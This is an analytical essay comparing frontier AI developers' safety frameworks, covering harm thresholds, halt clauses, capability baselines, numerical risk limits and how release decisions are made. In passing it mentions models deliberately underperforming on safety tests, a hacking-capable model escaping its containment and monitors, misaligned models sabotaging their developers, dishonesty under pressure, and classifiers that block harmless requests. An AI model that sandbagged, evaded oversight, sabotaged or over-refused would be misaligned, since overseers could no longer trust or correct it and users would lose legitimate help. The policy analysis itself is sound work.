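OpenAI mentions benefits mainly as the reason for building the models. It says, for example, that biological ability can unlock discoveries and cures but also make weapons easier to build. To explain how it accepts residual risk, OpenAI refers to the scale and probability of harm and whether safeguards are sufficient, but it includes no step that weighs these against a model's value.

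### How much harm is "severe"

OpenAI deliberately set high figures for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. It relies on other safety work for lesser harms. The figures in its newer Frontier Governance Framework are 40 times lower in lives and 200 times lower in money, if "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion.

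An attack on a hospital network that killed 60 people would therefore count under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. Yet for biology and cybersecurity, Tier 2 of the newer framework repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's description of High capability, and Tier 3 repeats most of its description of Critical. The lower figures widen the range of harms that OpenAI commits to considering, but they do not lower the level of ability a model needs to enter a higher tier.

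The two documents also differ on whether harm from separate incidents can be combined. The 50 deaths must come from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework has no such condition, so a hundred attacks that each killed 30 people could count as severe harm. But OpenAI tracks a danger under that framework only if people would feel the harm immediately or could not feasibly remedy it, which may exclude damage that builds up slowly.

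Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and does not define it with a general death toll or sum of money. The closest it comes to a figure is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so this benchmark is far above OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, although OpenAI also mentions millions of deaths when it describes biological risk at its Critical level. Without a general figure, readers could agree on what a model might do and still disagree about whether the result would be catastrophic.

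### Dangers with and without a threshold

A threshold constrains a developer only in the areas for which the developer has written one. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds an area to this list if it meets five criteria, which the company drew in part from Meta's framework:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
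- Evaluators can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools, for example those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI places nuclear and radiological weapons in its "research categories" rather than on the list, partly because it cannot fully study them without access to classified information. The research categories also include abilities such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests. OpenAI promises to study these categories further and, in some cases, to strengthen safeguards, but it does not promise a halt.

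OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in the 2023 beta of its framework and removed the category in version 2. The company argued that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond but denied that this excused OpenAI. The old Critical threshold described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to dismiss as a minor danger. In 2026 OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework but set no tiers for it, called its approach exploratory and expected to rely on measures such as monitoring after release.

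Anthropic's thresholds cover the production of known chemical and biological weapons, the production of novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They include no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's abilities could reach OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity without crossing an equivalent threshold at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

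In general terms, OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with "no ready precedent". It also words the thresholds separately for each area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
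| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal |
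| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist; or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The High biological threshold covers models that help novices make known weapons, and the Critical threshold covers models that help experts make novel ones or that work alone. A model that only helped trained experts make known weapons much faster would fit neither description, even though it might considerably raise the risk of an attack.

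For self-improvement, OpenAI gives the progress from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation, and one generation in four weeks as an example of the accelerated pace. That is a fifth of the 20 weeks that the example implies for 2024. Three months at the faster pace would produce about three generations, so by the time OpenAI could confirm that the acceleration had lasted several months, the model that started it would already have successors. OpenAI calls this measure a "lagging indicator" for that reason and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, which it does not define further.

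The required responses to High also differ. For biology, OpenAI requires security controls, and it requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model skilled at hacking might escape the systems that contain and monitor it. For self-improvement, it specifically requires only security controls. A model could therefore do the work of a mid-career engineer for every researcher at OpenAI without triggering the specific requirement for misalignment safeguards that cybersecurity has.

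### What the halt clause requires

The halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", which it could do without building them. The opening of the same document uses a stronger verb, promising that OpenAI will not deploy very capable models until it has "built" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is in development, and additional safeguards for models it only forecasts will reach Critical. These requirements are consistent with the halt clause if OpenAI must first specify what would meet a Critical standard and then put sufficient safeguards in place. But OpenAI uses the word "halt" only for the first step, and it does not state what should happen to a training run if it has specified the safeguards but not yet finished them.

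The clause also sets a deadline, because no halt begins if OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards before any model reaches the threshold. Version 2's appendix sets out safeguards and security controls only for High, so a model that crossed a Critical threshold the day after publication would have triggered the halt even on the weakest reading of the clause. OpenAI planned to update the framework before reaching Critical, which would have given it a chance to specify those safeguards in time.

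The wording for cybersecurity differs slightly and requires OpenAI to specify safeguards and "security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. The extra word "standards" may be a drafting slip, but taken literally it makes the condition easier to satisfy, because OpenAI could specify standards for the security controls without choosing the controls.

"Further development" is also ambiguous. It could mean only more training of the model that crossed the threshold, which would let OpenAI abandon that model and train a similar one. It could also include work on a successor, which would stop much of the company's research. The phrase might even cover training that makes a model safer. The 2023 beta expressly allowed such training during a halt, but the clause in version 2 contains no exemption. OpenAI lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests among its possible safeguards,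 so a halt on all training would rule out one way of reducing the danger. It is reasonable to assume an exemption, but someone would then have to decide which training counts as safety work.

The Frontier Governance Framework has firmer wording on release and softer wording on development. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it has "implemented" further mitigations. It may approve continued development and internal use if the residual risk is acceptable. The Tier 3 descriptions repeat the Critical wording for biology and cybersecurity but do not include an instruction to halt.

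### Abilities, uses and outcomes

Adding safeguards does not easily bring a model below a threshold based on ability. In version 2, OpenAI replaced the beta's "flawed" method of scoring each model again with its safeguards on with a separate assessment of each safeguard. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be capable of doing so, and under version 2 it stays at High or Critical however reliably it refuses. The drawback is that the threshold does not specify how much risk may remain, which gives OpenAI more discretion over that decision.

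Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as ability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. Such a system must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model might cross this threshold when it writes code across a whole company but not when it answers questions in a closed test, which gives developers a reason to restrict access. A company could also cross the threshold gradually, as its staff came to rely on a model, with no release or training run to prompt a new assessment.

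The threshold for automated research can depend on an outcome, such as faster AI progress. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, the use of AI in research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9, so two years' progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress to be five times as fast for several months, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling, which the company may either observe or expect.

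Crossing Anthropic's threshold has weaker consequences, however. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and more tests of its models and safeguards. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even a developer's own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. It says it cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit to those recommendations. The threshold therefore marks the point at which Anthropic thinks the industry needs stricter protection, but the company does not have to stop if that protection is missing.

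### Fixed and moving baselines

"Uplift" is the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve. If an attacker succeeds with probability *p* using the model and *p*₀ using the baseline tools, the uplift is *p* − *p*₀. The uplift therefore depends on which tools the baseline includes. Suppose that novices would succeed at making a weapon 1 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 5 per cent with everything available in 2026, and 7 per cent with a new model. The model's uplift is 6 percentage points measured from 2021 but 2 points measured from 2026. If a developer counted 5 points as meaningful, the model would cross the threshold only with the baseline fixed at 2021.

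A moving baseline can also miss a large increase that happens in small steps. If each of ten successive models added 2 percentage points and then became part of the baseline for the next, novices' success rate would rise from 5 to 25 per cent without any model crossing the threshold. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" creates this risk.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology avoids that problem but creates two others. As tools improve, almost every new model may far exceed the tools of 2021, including models that add nothing to what attackers already have. The High threshold would then permanently require safeguards for almost every new model and no longer separate the more dangerous ones from the rest. The baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. An evaluator can deny AI tools to a control group, but volunteers recruited in 2026 may already have learned their biology from a chatbot.

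Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for novel weapons. It asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline includes early chatbots, which OpenAI's excludes. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but it does not name a year, so anyone applying the test has to choose the comparison.

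OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no baseline year either. The Critical threshold describes what a model can do to "hardened" systems, so it rises as defences improve, although a rival's release does not change it directly. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, software that seemed well protected in 2025 may look weak two years later, and a model will need greater skill to reach Critical. This makes some sense, because the danger depends on the defences an attacker faces, but it also means the same model could fall on different sides of the threshold in different years.

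### Words that leave room for judgement

Fixing the baseline does not settle how much uplift is "meaningful" or how many systems are "many". If a model broke into 4 of 20 hardened industrial systems without help, one evaluator might count 4 as many because of the damage each breach could cause, while another might disagree because the other 16 held. OpenAI's definition does not resolve this. The phrase "all severity levels" is also awkward because, read literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most serious flaws.

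OpenAI's explanation of Astra's designation in September 2026 used looser wording than its framework. OpenAI wrote that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording is "without human intervention", which is stricter because a person might intervene once or twice without guiding every step. The announcement's summary also leaves out the severity of the flaws and the condition that the systems be critical. OpenAI may simply have been writing for a general audience, but if it applied the looser test, it treated Astra more cautiously than the framework required.

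Discretion can also work in a developer's favour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and objects that OpenAI has not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. Version 2 lists arguments that could justify a release and ways to test them, such as measuring how often expert testers get past a model's refusals. But OpenAI calls these examples illustrative and sets no pass mark for them, so the objection stands. In November 2026 OpenAI was still describing its test as whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's abilities and access.

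The usual reply is that precise tests written in advance go out of date. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records that the company updated its definitions for both automated research and novel weapons between two consecutive Risk Reports. OpenAI is cautious about fixed scores for a related reason. People keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. A model that stays under a fixed score at release might exceed it six months later with better tools. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

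The reply justifies revising tests, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the cutoff score undecided while a particular model is under review. Before testing each model, a developer could publish the score that would count as crossing a threshold, then revise it for the next model. OpenAI already sets such scores in advance for its automated tests, but it does not publish them in the framework, and its Safety Advisory Group may weigh other evidence before deciding.

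OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a more measurable trigger, in which AI developers would share capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity score would be harder to dispute than the word "many", provided that all developers used the same text. But perplexity reflects general ability, and a model may predict text well without being able to make a weapon or break into a power station. A developer whose model crossed a shared threshold would still need "sufficient safeguards" before going further, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

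## Numerical risk limits and why developers rarely state them

A developer could state how much risk it will accept, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear plants, and compare each model's risk with that figure instead of judging whether safeguards are "sufficient". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for such a limit: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. AI companies did not appear to have any such limits when the paper was written.

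### What a limit has to specify

A numerical limit needs a severity and a probability. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues prefer to multiply the two and state the maximum expected harm per unit of time. But such a limit treats a 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths the same as a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths, because each amounts to one expected death.

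Regulators who consider large accidents especially bad set a separate probability limit for each size of accident. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry uses a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, and every tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is therefore 1 in a billion per year. The same formula would set a limit of 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year for a million deaths, and nobody could show that an AI model met it.

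Some harms are hard to count in deaths or dollars. For these, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability. Their example is a chance of at most 10 per cent each year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether this limit covers all models together or each developer's models separately. If it covers all models, the whole industry shares the 10 per cent, and someone has to divide it up. If it applies to each developer, the risks add up across companies, as they do under the risk cap discussed earlier. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which favours the shared limit, but a developer cannot work out its own share from that total.

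The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so harm from a model released this year could fall outside the period. They also point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident. For rocket launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that sets separate limits for biology and cybersecurity has to divide its total limit between them.

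Finally, the limit has to specify which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest including attacks by malicious users but leaving out harm to workers whom AI displaces. Developers must also choose between limiting total risk and limiting marginal risk. The geographic scope is simpler to set. American nuclear regulators can consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but a limit for AI has to be global because people use the models everywhere and a cyberattack can hit any country.

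### Fixed ceilings in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several regulators. The figures vary widely, even for accidents of the same size.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
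| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit applies to each hour of flight, so the number of accidents it permits grows with the amount of flying. Campos and colleagues calculate that it allows one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would fly that many hours in 20 years. A limit for AI could apply to each model, each year or each million conversations, and the choice would greatly affect how much harm it permits.

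Many industries use two risk figures, as the British nuclear regulator does. A risk above the higher figure is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from a British law of 1974. This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

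ALARP can require safeguards that an ordinary cost-benefit test would not. Suppose that society values preventing one death at $10 million, and that a safeguard would reduce expected deaths by 0.1. The safeguard is worth $1 million, so an ordinary test would require it only if it cost less than that. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to install it at a cost of $2 million, but not at $100 million. Whether a cost between those two is "grossly disproportionate" is a matter of judgement, and critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

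This arrangement combines a risk cap with a cost-benefit rule that favours safety. It is stricter than the simple cap described earlier, under which a company need not reduce risk that is already below the limit. A developer that adopted ALARP would have to keep improving its safeguards even after its models had met the limit.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators must consider benefits when they set a risk limit but should ignore them when they apply it. When American nuclear regulators chose their safety goals, for example, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. British regulators looked at the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it may not reflect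 the value of a scientific advance.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. An AI developer that did the same would have to choose among widely different limits. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the British ceiling in the table is 100,000 times as high as the Swiss one, although the two cover different activities.

### Deciding releases or informing them

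In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with a limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Koessler and colleagues think AI developers' risk estimates are still too poor for developers to rely on this method. They recommend that a developer define a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on plants.

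To get from a risk limit to a capability threshold, a developer needs a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. The developer looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, and then for safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. To find that level, Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, that experts could identify the hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A collection of such tasks would make a test whose results relate to real-world harm.

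Campos and colleagues would pause development if a developer could not make its safeguards strong enough to keep risk within the limit. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. In their view, a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, either because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A limit used this way is not absolute, because a large enough benefit can override it. Exceeding it could still, for example, require the company to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

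Both papers say that regulators should ideally set the limits, as the FAA does for aircraft. A company that sets its own limits has a reason to make them lax, because other people would suffer much of the harm.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numerical conditions for release. Its framework of 30 December 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (xAI, 2025). The framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

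Neither figure is a probability of harm. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers a broader set of harmful queries, the response rate is the share of queries the model answered but should have refused. To convert such a rate into the probability of an attack, xAI would need to know how many users intend harm, how often they try, how much the answers help, and whether those users could complete the remaining steps themselves.

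If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted queries at random, a user who asked for the same information in 20 different ways would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real models do not answer at random, so the chance could be higher or lower, and it would be zero if the model refused every version of the request. A model that answered only the most dangerous 4 per cent of queries would pass xAI's test while giving attackers the information they most wanted. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported in April that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under adversarial attack. This is useful evidence about one safeguard, but it is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

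The MASK limit has an even weaker connection to harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch's critique of an earlier version of the framework with the same two limits, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that meant to sabotage its developer's work could answer honestly throughout the test. xAI also did not treat the limit as strict. It played down the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, saying it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the limit was a condition for deployment and had no exemption for particular uses, as AI Lab Watch points out.

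The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both figures from its acceptance test. xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if the risks are "acceptable", after allowing a margin of safety. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, but it does not say what probability it would refuse to accept. It adds that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly.

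The new version borrows terms from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code commit to setting "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and explaining how these guide their decisions. However, a measurable threshold need not be a probability. OpenAI's risk tiers, for example, describe what a model can do.

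### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each was scored from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary commitment), and vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher made the first assessment for governance and another for the other three areas, then two more reviewed all the scores.

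| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Scores for setting a risk tolerance, which is part of risk analysis and evaluation, were lower still. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Meta did best because it names outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI gives numbers for severe harm, and so did the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, which referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. All three companies described how severe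 the harm would be, but none said how likely it would have to be for the company to stop.

No developer combined severity and probability in its risk tolerance, and hardly any explained how they had chosen one. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent on seeking outside guidance because it mentioned research and industry forums, while nearly every other developer scored zero. Stelling and colleagues also looked for an explanation of why each capability threshold, together with the safeguards it triggers, would keep the remaining risk within the developer's tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent, because it explained why certain abilities call for certain levels of security, but no developer showed in advance that its thresholds were set correctly.

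The scores measure whether a commitment exists in writing, not whether it is good. A developer that announced it would tolerate a 50 per cent annual chance of a million deaths could score well on the criterion for a quantitative tolerance. A company may also take more or less care in private than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues write that no developer set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on a model's refusals. This looks doubtful, because xAI's August 2025 framework already included a limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries.

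The evaluators also had some ties to their subject. They work or worked at SaferAI, the organisation behind the paper by Campos and colleagues that their criteria come from. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The evaluators disclosed these ties and published their reasons for every score. They call the criteria an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of experience. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's framework and the frameworks that OpenAI and xAI published in mid-2026.

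### The dispute over false precision

Critics argue that a developer cannot show a risk is acceptable unless it has said how much risk it accepts. Campos and colleagues add that every developer already has a tolerance in practice, because it accepts whatever risk remains after it has chosen its safeguards. Outsiders cannot see how large that risk is. If the developer stated its tolerance, outsiders would notice when it accepted more risk than before.

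Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the argument more forcefully in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for estimating it. One of their examples is highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its commitments at the time because it considered the ability too poorly understood. They argue that Anthropic could have justified leaving it out with a well-supported estimate that the risk was below some percentage, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk.

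Collman and colleagues would accept a guess as a starting point if the company revised it as it learned more. They cite NASA as an organisation that frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. An AI company would publish its numbers largely so that outsiders could dispute them. Collman and colleagues want a developer to halt when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits, which is a cost-benefit rule with published figures rather than a risk cap. They also believe that anyone who built superintelligence today would most likely cause a disaster, so they expect honest figures to count against the companies.

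The main objection to numerical risk limits is that the figures would look more exact than the evidence allows. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk limits in principle, consider this the strongest argument against relying on them. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand AI systems poorly. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Estimates therefore have to come mostly from theoretical models and expert opinion.

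Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an attack into steps and asking a different person to assess each one, which makes it harder for anybody to manipulate the overall estimate. For a biological weapon, the steps might be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If each assessor put the chance of success at 1 in 10, the overall chance would be 1 in 100,000. But if every estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 3.2 million to 1 in 3,125. Developers could not tell from this estimate whether a model met a limit of 1 in 100,000. The true figure would reach either extreme only if all five assessors erred in the same direction, which could happen if they all underestimated the attackers' skill. The calculation also omits any method of attack that nobody thought of.

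Developers also face commercial pressure to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a formal calculation would give low estimates "an added veneer of plausibility", and suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors.

Developers tend to cite uncertainty when they explain what their frameworks leave out. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind attached no acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds because it considered the thresholds exploratory, and Cohere excluded self-replicating AI partly because research on its likelihood was immature. Microsoft's February 2026 framework describes flexible processes that can adopt better risk-management techniques as they mature. Such uncertainty is a good reason not to publish a precise probability, but it does not show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

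*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field in April and found no stable scientific consensus. It attributes the field's unsolved problems to a lack of agreement among researchers, conflicts with established risk management, or a failure to apply accepted methods. Collman and colleagues blame the absence of numerical limits largely on the last of these. Stelling and colleagues are less certain, and suggest that good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every one of their criteria would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation.

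The standards also define risk differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general standard, ISO 31000, includes opportunities as well as harms, while the safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, includes only the probability and severity of harm. A developer that used the broader definition could count a model's benefits as part of the risk it was trying to limit, so the limit would again depend on the trade-off between benefits and harms. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety standard.

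Rough estimates would cause less trouble if developers used them to compare dangers instead of to approve individual models. Suppose a company estimates that its threshold for biology allows 100 times as much risk as its threshold for cybersecurity. Even if one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the biology threshold still allows at least ten times as much risk, and the company has a good reason to tighten it. The company doesn't need to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 to reach that conclusion.

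## How developers judge that a threshold is crossed and that safeguards suffice

A developer that publishes no numerical limit on risk still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic run many tests, but senior staff interpret the results. How strict a threshold is in practice depends on their interpretation, particularly when the tests give no clear answer.

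### One decision under OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy outside the company. In less obvious cases, such as an update to an existing model, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

OpenAI staff begin with automated tests, which the company calls scalable evaluations. In biology, these measure how well the model can help with each stage of making a weapon and whether it can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find ways around refusals, and they give it the best supporting software available. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical, so this step is closer to a fixed test than any later one.

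Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that a model scoring above the indicative threshold has not reached High, because its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about whether the tests were sound. If the group wants to know more, it can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside organisation, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The group decides whether and when to request one, even if the automated results suggest that a model is near Critical.

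If the group finds that the model is High, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each, how to measure them, and how well they must perform. These requirements can be numerical, but OpenAI sets them for each deployment. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. One such argument is enough for each known route to harm if it addresses that route "sufficiently".

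The Safeguards Report contains this evidence, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable limitations. The group decides how confident it needs to be that the safeguards suffice, and recommends deployment if it is that confident. Otherwise it can request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a more restricted release.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. He can reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Neither the chief executive nor the board has to apply a further test.

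Because these decisions rely heavily on judgement, it matters who makes them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What "sufficiently minimize" allows

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides for each deployment how far a risk must be reduced to "sufficiently minimize" it. This is less demanding than the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle for British nuclear plants, because OpenAI can stop once the group is satisfied.

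Suppose expert testers need 200 hours to find a reliable way past one model's refusals, but only 40 hours for its successor. The group could approve both, either for a good reason, such as better monitoring that would catch attackers sooner, or because it had become used to taking risks. A reader who saw only the approvals could not tell which. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact the results to protect safety or intellectual property.

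OpenAI doesn't fix one standard in advance because releases differ. A model with a few hundred vetted customers doesn't need the same protection as one that anyone can use, and a safeguard that works for a chatbot may not work for a system that acts on its own. These differences are a reason to vary the safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave the acceptable level of risk open, because OpenAI could hold every release to the same level and meet it with different safeguards.

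In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a more measurable standard for one part of the problem. It aimed to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The comparison measures how thoroughly Anthropic looks for weaknesses, but it does not establish how many would be too many, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

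### Two errors and the burden of proof

A developer that wrongly judges a model dangerous imposes unnecessary safeguards on legitimate users, while one that wrongly judges a model harmless leaves the public exposed to its dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that letting very few dangerous requests through means blocking many harmless ones. In the same reply, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's classifiers are and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

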